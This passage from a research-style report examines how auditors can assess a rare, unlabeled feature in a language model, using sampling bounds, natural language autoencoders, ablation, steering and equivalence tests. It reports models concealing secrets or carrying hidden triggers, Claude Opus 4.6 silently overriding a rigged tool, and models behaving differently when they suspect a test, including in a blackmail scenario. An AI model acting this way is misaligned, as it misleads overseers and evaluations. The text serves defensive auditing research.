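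Risk can grow quickly under such a law. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the law it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. An auditor who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have seen the dangerous activation.

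Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

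Their largest deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and they did not study deployment queries that differ in kind from test queries. They point out that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. The method also works only if the dangerous cases lie at the extreme of a trend already visible in the sample. The firings of feature 8141 on timetables and parish registers show no such trend, because the model never comes close to writing an insecure program in response to them.

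### Searching for the worst input

An auditor can try to build a dangerous input instead of waiting for one. A typical search starts with some text and uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible token replacement would increase a chosen score. It then makes a promising replacement and repeats. Wu and Hilton's second version of importance sampling searches this way to increase the model's score for the target token. An auditor could instead search for inputs that increase an unlabeled feature's activation.

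The text that activates a feature most strongly is not necessarily the most dangerous. Feature 8141 causes harm at ordinary strength when it fires during a deployment task, so a search for maximum strength might return many badly disordered dates and miss the problem. A more useful search would look for text that both activates the feature and makes the model more likely to produce the hazardous output.

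If a search finds a dangerous input, that proves one exists, even if a sample contains none. Jones and colleagues note that searches can also mislead. A search may find an input so strange that it would never come up in practice. It may also miss a dangerous input because it explored the wrong kind of input or stopped at a local optimum, a text that no single replacement improves even though a very different text would do better.

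Some searches have no realistic chance of success. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a seemingly random string. Finding an input that gives a particular string is computationally infeasible, but estimating the probability of that string is easy, since all strings are about equally likely. In such a case, a failed search gives no evidence about whether a dangerous input exists. Theoretical work in cryptography has shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a trigger in it that no efficient test would detect.

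Looking inside the finished model might not help either. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe that anyone can scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone had scrambled a model's weights this way, inspecting them would be hopeless in the worst case. The center proposes watching the training process and recording structure as it forms, but outside auditors who receive only the finished model could not do this.

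### Estimating without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, wants to calculate the probability of rare behavior from a network's weights instead of running the network many times. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates why this could take much less computation. If a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10^−18, and seeing it once by plain sampling would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knows how the conditions combine can estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results.

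The same reasoning could apply to feature 8141. Suppose one firing in 40 comes from a change log, one in 50 comes from a deployment task, and the two are independent. A few hundred firings would give a rough estimate of each rate, and multiplying the rates gives one in 2,000 for firings that involve both. But the auditor of an unlabeled feature doesn't know to count these two conditions. If change logs and deployment tasks tended to occur together, the product would also be too low.

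ARC wants an algorithm to find and use such structure without a person having to understand it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a first step for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of neural network. The algorithm starts from a known distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations layer by layer, tracking their averages, how they vary together, and higher-order statistics that describe departures from a bell curve.

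They tested the algorithm on rare events in networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the last of which only checked whether a value exceeded a threshold. The algorithm used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling becomes worse than guessing zero once the true probability falls below about one in 5,695. The algorithm's error stayed under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it remained better than every alternative they tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

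These networks were untrained, with random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make specific, complicated departures from a bell curve important, and that the current algorithm does not identify which ones to track. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. AIcrowd, which runs a public contest on this problem with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

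In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, estimates about a 10 percent chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers. The riskier part of the plan is the assumption that explaining a network's behavior is not much harder than training the network to produce it. He puts the odds that this is true at "less than 50-50". For now, auditors of commercial models cannot rely on this approach.

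### Features that never fire

All the sampling methods assume that the auditor has a feature to sample. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, questioned this assumption in response to a safety case sketch by Roger Grosse of Anthropic. In the sketch, the developer would monitor "features of high concern", such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and withdraw the model if these features fired more than a handful of times in deployment.

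Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find such features. If the plan is to withdraw the model whenever they fire, they must almost never fire in ordinary use. But a dictionary generally learns only features that occur in its training data, so it may never learn these. If it doesn't, there are no samples of the feature to check, so n is zero and the rule of three gives no bound.

He suggested several ways to collect the missing data. Researchers could train the dictionary on the model as it was before safety training and hope the features carry over. They could feed the model transcripts of harmful behavior that it did not write, or alter its activations to make it misbehave. They could also instruct it to behave badly, though he doubted this would be enough, because a safe model should refuse to do something catastrophic even when told to.

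All of these methods depend on the same feature firing when the model misbehaves on its own. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. He was more hopeful about features that are dangerous only in some contexts. A model may lie harmlessly when it plays a dishonest car salesman, and a deception feature found there might also fire when the model says code is safe after hiding a backdoor in it. Researchers would still need to test whether it does, ideally on several realistic models with known flaws.

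Grosse agreed that finding these features was an open problem and said it was not obvious that anyone would solve it. He considered Goldowsky-Dill's suggestions plausible. He also thought that perhaps no single feature would be a reliable enough sign of bad intent, in which case a rule could combine several. For example, the monitor might raise an alarm when a harmful-intent feature fires and the features that attribute the thought to a fictional character do not.

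Combining features would reduce false alarms from fiction, and it suits cases like feature 8141, which is dangerous only alongside a deployment task. But it doesn't answer Goldowsky-Dill's main objection, because researchers would still need examples of real misbehavior to check that the combination fires when it should. The objection also means that an auditor gains less from clearing every feature in the dictionary, because the rarest hazards may have no feature there.

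## Would a written description settle the matter?

An auditor who can't sample enough firings to rule out a rare hazard might try to label the feature instead. Sometimes a better display would be enough. With longer exemplars of feature 8141, a careful reader might notice that the dates run backwards.

It is unclear how often this works. In a 2024 April Fools' post about randomly selected dictionary features, several looked meaningless until the researchers changed the display. For example, they kept lengthening the passages around a feature that fired on DNA sequences until they supposedly found that it responded to one species of rat. The post isn't evidence that unlabeled features generally have a hidden meaning, but it parodies a real mistake. People who keep adjusting a display until they see a pattern will often see one, just as annotators saw patterns along most of the random directions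 in BERT. An auditor who finds a label this way should measure its precision and recall on text that wasn't used to find it.

### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) presents a newer method that produces descriptions without exemplars. The method trains two language models as a pair. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training repeats four steps.

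1. The model under study reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The researchers insert h where one of the prompt's tokens would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and computes its own version of the activation, ĥ.
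4. The researchers measure the squared distance between h and ĥ. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to train the verbalizer to write texts that lead to a smaller distance.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect recovery. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

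Text can score well without being true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the score rose. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a model reading each passage would be thinking. During reinforcement learning, they also penalized the verbalizer for drifting from its earlier way of writing.

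### What the NLA found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the switch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

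In another case, the team gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The team checked this account with an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced one another and the output. It showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

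It was harder to check whether the model suspected that it was being tested, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions indicated this suspicion on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark and less than 1 percent of real conversations with users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model toward awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, although several of these differences were within the noise.

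### Picking out a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation from a description cannot confirm the description. They separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains what the state does. Suppose a natural language autoencoder describes a state as active on apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the apologetic words to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the reconstruction score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words moved the reconstructed activation.

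Intervening on the model tests a description in a different way. If an internal state represents Texas, replacing it with one that represents California should change the model's answer about a state capital from Austin to Sacramento. If the description is wrong, the answer may not change this way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran tests of this kind. When the model was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the NLA's description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference between the two results, and the model changed its rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the state to the output, but point out that the evidence came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. They also argue that the tests of suspicion show only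 that some state differs between tests and real use. A state that tracked benchmark formatting would have differed in the same way.

This objection is narrower than the paper's title suggests, since it does not show that the descriptions are usually wrong. Šekrst and Geld also acknowledge that Anthropic supported its case studies with other methods. Their more serious point for an audit is that such checks are easiest for ordinary behavior, such as answering in the wrong language. For a hidden objective or strategic deception in a commercial model, there may be nothing to check the description against.

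### Can false descriptions score well?

A written description can score well and still be false, at least in a small model. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the usual way and one whose starting summaries were deliberately false. The ordinary NLA reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70. The one trained on falsehoods reached 0.68, although a language model judged 99.3 percent of its claims about the passages to be false or implausible. Even for the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning as its FVE improved.

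One likely reason is that both NLAs usually got the last word of the passage right. Another NLA, trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, still scored 0.67. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate, but mainly about general themes. About 64 percent of its claims about a passage's theme were right, compared with 24 percent of its claims about details.

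In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a publicly released NLA for the same Qwen model. The descriptions as a whole reconstructed the activations well, but the reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2 percent of the claims, which is a lower bound because the test misses some real dependence. Dingeto's other tests suggest that many specific facts were barely present in the activation, so the verbalizer may have been filling gaps with guesses.

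Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to choose between competing descriptions. It chose the right description over one of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same description with one claim made false, it chose the original only 60.2 percent of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which may be no better than chance. However, Denamganaï assumed that the autoencoder's original descriptions were true. If many of them contained errors, some comparisons were between two false descriptions, and a result near 50 percent would be weaker evidence about the reconstructor.

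Some evidence favors written descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about a passage harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Both patterns held only on average, and the deletion results were too noisy to verify any individual claim. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made descriptions more accurate by adding a reward for verifiably true claims late in training. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward covers only claims that can be checked against the passage, but an auditor mostly needs to know what the model is doing with the passage.

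### What a description can leave out

A true description can still omit the hazard. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained, and each description covers one token in one layer. Bazzani and Mossing studied versions of Qwen3-8B trained to conceal a secret word. For six of these models, the NLA revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the layer it had been trained on. Providing activations from many layers to the verbalizer helped.

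Descriptions that reconstruct the activation better are not always more useful. As Bazzani and Mossing continued training, the reconstruction score rose, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying the mathematical techniques the model was using or when a passage was written. Descriptions have limited length, and training favors the information that most helps recover the activation, which may not be what an auditor wants to know.

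The clearest example of an omission comes from a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each response, and these descriptions revealed the suspicion less often than reading the response did. Even descriptions of tokens next to the model's own statement did not mention the suspicion. The team also raises the possibility that a model cannot put some of its information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior that someone trained into it.

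Describing every token is impractical because each description takes about 500 tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Feature 8141 fires harmfully about once in 200 million tokens of real use, so the described tokens may include none of its harmful firings. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator will treat the absence of a worrying description as exoneration. That would be a serious mistake when so few tokens are described.

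### Does the text say what causes what?

A safety claim is about causes, such as that a feature does not lead the model to omit a security check. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether interpretability tools help predict causes in ordinary model behavior. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. They collected many such edits, only some of which changed the model's behavior, and asked another model to predict which would.

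The predictor did no better with NLA descriptions, labeled dictionary features, or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they stated outright that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

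The test does not show that the tools are useless. The predictor already had the transcript, which may have contained most of the available clues, and the same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviors that researchers planted. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's activations may hold little information about how it would behave on a different prompt, in which case a better verbalizer would not solve the problem.

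### A whole activation is not a feature

The auditor is asking about feature 8141, but even a perfect NLA would describe a whole activation, to which many features contribute at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a given phrase. When feature 8141 fires during a deployment task, the NLA might correctly describe the model as writing a server script from a change log but omit the dates.

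Training also gives the verbalizer little reason to mention a small contribution. Suppose the feature's contribution is a tenth as long as the whole activation and lies at right angles to everything else. Because the score uses squared distance, omitting the contribution from the description adds only about 1 percent of the activation's squared length to the error. The contribution could still tip the model toward leaving out the security check.

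An auditor could give the verbalizer the feature's direction alone, or the difference between the activation with and without the feature. But the verbalizer learned from whole activations, so it may not reliably describe part of one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had an NLA describe the difference between a model's activations and those of a version trained to conceal a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the altered models, and further training on differences improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing added directions for 58 known concepts to a model's activations and checked whether the descriptions mentioned them.

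These experiments are encouraging, but the researchers in both knew the right answer in advance and could recognize it. An auditor examining an unlabeled feature would have only the text and no independent way to tell a correct description from a fluent guess.

### Why a harmless label doesn't clear a feature

A label found late can be wrong in the same way as any other. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can score well on prediction even if it captures only something correlated with what the feature does, as with the coffee feature that fired on "coffin". Even if the auditor found the exact label for feature 8141, "an entry dated earlier than the one above it", the feature would still lead the model to omit the security check. The label would predict nearly every firing, but it sounds harmless.

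A label that sounds safe needs stronger evidence than one that sounds dangerous, because a mistaken safe label is likely to end the testing, while a mistaken dangerous one usually leads only to some unnecessary testing. Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors record a claim about what a state does only after it passes an intervention test, and that reports list untested claims separately as hypotheses. They suggest editing the claim in an NLA description and passing both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction does not change, the reconstruction score does not support the claim. If it does change, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also favors sorting claims about dictionary features by how reliable they are.

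A correct label still helps the auditor decide what to test. With the exact label for feature 8141, the auditor could put out-of-order dates into every kind of task the coding assistant performs, including deployment scripts, and check the programs it writes.

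## What does it show if changing the feature causes no harm?

The auditor turned feature 8141 off, then pushed it far above its usual strength, and saw no hazardous output on 1,000 prompts in either case. Because the auditor changed the feature and observed the model's response, the result is causal evidence, unlike a label or a set of exemplars. But there could be explanations for the result other than the feature being harmless.

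### Turning a feature off and pushing it up

Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution, its strength f times its direction d, from the activation x:

x → x − f·d

Steering adds a chosen amount γ of the direction:

x → x + γ·d

The later layers then run on the altered activation. The auditor runs the same prompts with and without the change, counts the hazardous outputs, and reports

Δ = hazard rate with the change − hazard rate without it

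If ablation lowers the hazard rate, the feature contributes to the hazard. If ablation raises the rate, the feature was suppressing the hazard. If steering raises the rate, the feature's direction can produce the hazard at the steering strength used.

Ablation can lower a hazard rate only if the rate is above zero. The unaltered model produced no hazardous output on the auditor's 1,000 prompts, so ablating feature 8141 could have shown that the feature prevents harm, but not that it causes harm.

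Ablation also changes nothing on tokens where the feature does not fire. At one firing per 100,000 tokens, feature 8141 would fire about five times in 1,000 runs of 500 tokens each, so ablation would leave about 995 of the runs unchanged.

### Features with nothing to remove

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measures how often a feature that seems to represent a concept is inactive when the concept is present, leaving nothing to ablate. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 known concepts into eight numbers, and the network kept 22 of the concepts. Bal then trained two dictionaries on the network's activations, one good and one deliberately poor, and paired each of the 22 concepts with the feature whose direction was closest. By a common standard, a dictionary has recovered a concept if the cosine similarity between the two directions is at least 0.90. Bal also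 presented each concept alone and checked whether the paired feature fired, whether ablating it lowered the network's output for that concept, and whether steering with it raised that output.

In the good dictionary, 2 of the 22 paired features (9 percent) never fired on 500 inputs containing their concept, although both had a cosine similarity above 0.999. Bal calls such features causally inert. In the poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 (77 percent) were inert. The paper's abstract describes these 17 as having passed the 0.90 standard, but according to its results only one did. In a more tightly controlled rerun, 3 of the 18 features that passed in the poor dictionary (17 percent) were inert. Bal also tested a published dictionary for GPT-2 with 83 concepts and a looser standard of 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, too few to estimate a rate, and one of them (14 percent) had an inert feature.

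The inert features in the good dictionary arose because the toy network had stored some concepts in pairs that pointed in opposite directions along the same line. The dictionary learned one feature for each line, and because a feature's strength can't be negative, it fired for only one of the two concepts. When Bal steered one of these features in the negative direction, the output for the undetected concept rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. Five features across the two dictionaries behaved this way. Monitoring or ablating them would reveal no link to the undetected concept, but steering them could still produce it.

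These numbers come from a tiny network and mostly from one training run, so they don't predict rates in a commercial model. They do support two easy precautions, which are to report how many test prompts made the feature fire and to steer in both directions.

### When something else does the same job

Suppose either of two features is enough to make the model treat the security check as already in place. If the auditor ablates one, the model still leaves out the check because of the other. An auditor who tested features one at a time would see no change from either and might clear both. Testing every pair in a dictionary of 65,536 features would take about 2.1 billion experiments.

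*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar pattern in an image classifier. Suppressing any one of eight selected features never changed the predicted aircraft, because the evidence was spread across several features and locations in the image.

Ablating a group of features can reveal effects that single ablations miss. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected features that seemed to help a language model learn a task from examples in its prompt. On one task, ablating nine of them together cut accuracy from 100 percent to 18.4 percent. Ablating nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6 percent on average, so the drop was not simply the result of removing nine features. In other combinations of task and dictionary, the drop was as small as 4.3 percentage points.

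For an unlabeled feature, the auditor first has to work out which features belong in the group. The auditor can start with features that fire on the same tokens, or by tracing the feature's influence through intermediate features. The right group also depends on the dictionary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares dictionaries trained from different random starting points and allows up to eight features in one to stand in for a single feature in another.

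### Do later layers repair the damage?

Researchers have repeatedly found that when they ablate part of a model, later parts change their output in a way that partly preserves the behavior, which they call self-repair. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some later neurons always counteract an earlier neuron's signal. In their account, ablating the earlier neuron removes both the signal and the opposition to it, and no backup switches on.

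They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. The team varied the signal λ from these neurons between 1, its normal value, and −1, its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct answer, and fitted a straight line:

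contribution = a + sλ

A counterweight is a later unit whose contribution rises as the signal weakens, so its slope s is negative. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between reasonably well.

Setting a neuron to zero doesn't necessarily remove its information. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on true statements and 3 on the matching false ones, so its neutral value is 4. Zero is four times as far from neutral as 3 is, in the same direction, so setting the neuron to zero gives later layers an exaggerated signal for "false". This is less of a problem for a dictionary feature such as 8141, which is already at zero on nearly all tokens.

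If later layers always offset a feature's effect, the feature is harmless in that model and the auditor's result is correct. But they might offset it only on the test prompts, or stop doing so when the developer updates the model. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one token position, so it is unclear how much the offset varies.

### Why some researchers prefer steering

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used steering rather than ablation to study the features behind Gemma 3's assistant character and role-played personas. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behavior they knew it was tied to. They suggest that the dictionary may have split one concept among several features, and that the model can recover information at one token after ablation removes it at another. Steering adds a signal instead of removing one of several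 copies, so the remaining copies can't mask its effect. They steered each feature up and down by twice its peak strength and collected 72 responses.

Steering in only one direction could miss protective features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow bad examples. Several features had become less active in these models, and steering toward them made the models behave well again. But steering the original model against many of the same features had little effect. An auditor who tested only whether these features could push the original model toward harm would have found little evidence of their protective role.

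Ablation has the advantage that the auditor doesn't have to choose a strength, because the feature's own activity determines how much to subtract. With steering, the auditor must choose γ, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to convert verbs to the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. Their steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical change in activation between prompts that did and did not demonstrate the task. At full size, the vectors produced 54 and 82 percent of the effect of copying in the correct activations at the chosen layer and every later one. When shrunk to the size of that typical change, they produced 0.7 and 1.7 percent.

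A small push may not change the answer even along a direction that can control it, and a large push may change the answer by putting the model in a state it never reaches by itself. In the Qwen model, pushes of the same size along three other meaningful directions worked at least as well as a push along the intended one.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 dictionaries for three models and found that amplifying a typical feature barely changed the model's confidence in its next token. Dictionaries with more interpretable features were only slightly better for steering, with a rank correlation of about 0.30, and the correlation vanished when they used only the features that changed the model's confidence most. An auditor should therefore expect most features to have no visible effect at a given strength, and a good label would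 not make that result much more informative.

Steering a feature too strongly can also hide a hazard. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of ability under steering as a result of moving activations outside their normal region. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that steering in a straight line tended to produce predictions unlike the intended ones, while following the curve of the model's own activations kept predictions closer. Steering feature 8141 at five times its highest observed strength made the model write more dates and lists. If the model also stopped writing working programs, the test could not show whether the feature leads it to write insecure ones.

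The auditor can check for this by trying a range of strengths and reporting both the hazard rate and the share of answers that are still competent. Comparing the altered activations with normal ones also helps. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the altered activations were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long as the originals, while natural activations at the same positions typically differed from one another by factors of 0.90 to 1.11. Staying in this range makes it less likely that disruption caused an effect, but the strengths it allows may be too weak to reveal what the direction can do.

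### Did the prompts give the model a chance to do harm?

A model that isn't writing a network program can't omit that program's security check, so steering can't produce this hazard on prompts that don't call for such a program. The auditor should count the prompts that do and report the hazard rate for them separately.

A model can also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. *Balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision*, a forum post, describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior. When the researchers subtracted a direction linked to awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to 8 percent. The steering itself may have caused part of the rise, but the result still shows that a rate of zero can depend on the model's state during the test.

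### What should the auditor compare the result with?

A negative result is more convincing if the same test can detect a known effect. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applies this standard to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Researchers often say that a head has a particular role if ablating it harms performance on a task, its activation reveals which task the model is doing, and restoring the activation recovers performance. Quirke added a harder test: moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different calculation.

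In one case, Qwen was adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring one head's activation repaired 82 percent of the damage from ablation. Moving that activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, which suggested that the head carried the instruction to add. But an activation from a prompt with the same calculation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying general context, and the other tests had made its role look more specific. No head that Quirke tested passed all four tests, although the full set of controls covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task.

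Quirke did not conclude that the heads lacked such instructions. The method could steer Qwen toward a known task when the prompt left the task open, raising the success rate from 27 to 80 percent. The same vector never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for another task, so a failed transfer in that kind of prompt could reflect the method's weakness. Quirke also steered Qwen toward a different operation in longer calculations and saw the new operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials. That puts the upper limit on the success rate at 10.9 percent, well below the 30 percent effect that Quirke had chosen in advance as the reference. This rules out a large effect for that direction and setting, but not a small one.

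Comparing a feature's effect with the effects of unrelated features helps show whether it is unusual. On its alignment blog, OpenAI plots each feature's effect on the rate of misaligned answers beside the typical range for random features.

The result can also depend on the choice of comparison. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied models that look for signs of misconduct in workplace activity logs. Angdembay removed selected features and compared the effect with that of a control edit, which was as similar as possible to the removal but kept the features. Different measures of similarity give different controls. In 33 of 34 runs, a small change to the measure, chosen to be unfavorable, removed at least 58 percent of the difference between the two effects or reversed it. The change was at most 18 percent of the distance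 between two standard measures, and random changes of the same size usually left the difference intact.

A developer who wanted to clear a feature could look for a control that made its effect disappear, and routine checks with random changes probably wouldn't expose this. Angdembay recommends choosing the measure before seeing any results and reporting how far the measure would have to change to erase the effect.

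### "No significant effect" is not "no effect"

Even with well-chosen prompts and controls, chance limits what the auditor can conclude. Suppose the unaltered model gives a hazardous output on 20 of 2,000 prompts (1.0 percent), and the steered model does so on 22 of another 2,000 (1.1 percent). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.010 × 0.990 / 2,000 + 0.011 × 0.989 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0032

The standard error of the difference is 0.32 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.5 to +0.7 points. It includes zero, so a conventional test would find no significant difference. But it also includes a rise from 1.0 to 1.7 percent, which would mean 70,000 more hazardous outputs in 10 million uses.

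*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a non-significant result as evidence against only the effects that the experiment was large enough to detect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) estimates that an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard errors. With 2,000 prompts per condition, that is about 0.9 percentage points, so the auditor could reliably detect an increase only if the hazard rate nearly doubled.

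To support a claim that the effect is negligible, the auditor needs an equivalence test. Before collecting data, the auditor chooses a margin, the smallest change in the hazard rate that would matter. The test succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin on either side of zero. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review, explains that the usual test at the 5 percent level uses a 90 percent interval because it combines two one-sided tests. In the example, this interval runs from −0.4 to +0.6 points, so the feature fails with a margin of 0.5 points and passes with a margin of 1 point, although the wider margin would allow the hazard rate to double.

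More prompts narrow the interval slowly. The table assumes that both conditions have an observed hazard rate of 1.0 percent.

| Prompts per condition | 90% interval for the change | Extra hazardous outputs still possible in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | ±0.52 points | 52,000 |
| 10,000 | ±0.23 points | 23,000 |
| 50,000 | ±0.10 points | 10,000 |
| 200,000 | ±0.05 points | 5,000 |

An auditor who chose the margin after seeing the data could always find one that the feature passes, and drug regulators expect companies to set margins in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculates its margins from the data, so it calls them exclusion bounds, which rule out effects above a certain size without declaring equivalence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also reports the tightest margin its data support, partly because more than 11,000 paired trials would make even trivial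 effects statistically significant. The tightest margin is useful in an audit because readers can compare it with the risk they are willing to accept. But a claim that the effect is negligible still needs a margin justified beforehand.

These formulas fail when neither condition produces a hazardous output, as in the audit of feature 8141. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. The rule of three still works, and here it gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent.

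Running the same prompts in both conditions usually narrows the interval. Suppose 18 prompts in the earlier example led to a hazardous output both with and without steering, 2 only without it, and 4 only with it. The rates are still 1.0 and 1.1 percent, but the 95 percent interval for the difference shrinks to roughly −0.1 to +0.3 points.

For a rare feature, though, a narrow interval can be almost meaningless. Feature 8141 fires about ten times in 2,000 prompts of 500 tokens each. If the auditor ablates it on those prompts and keeps the model's random choices the same, at most about ten answers can change, so the hazard rate can change by at most about 0.5 percentage points. With a margin of 1 point, the feature would pass even if ablation changed all ten answers.

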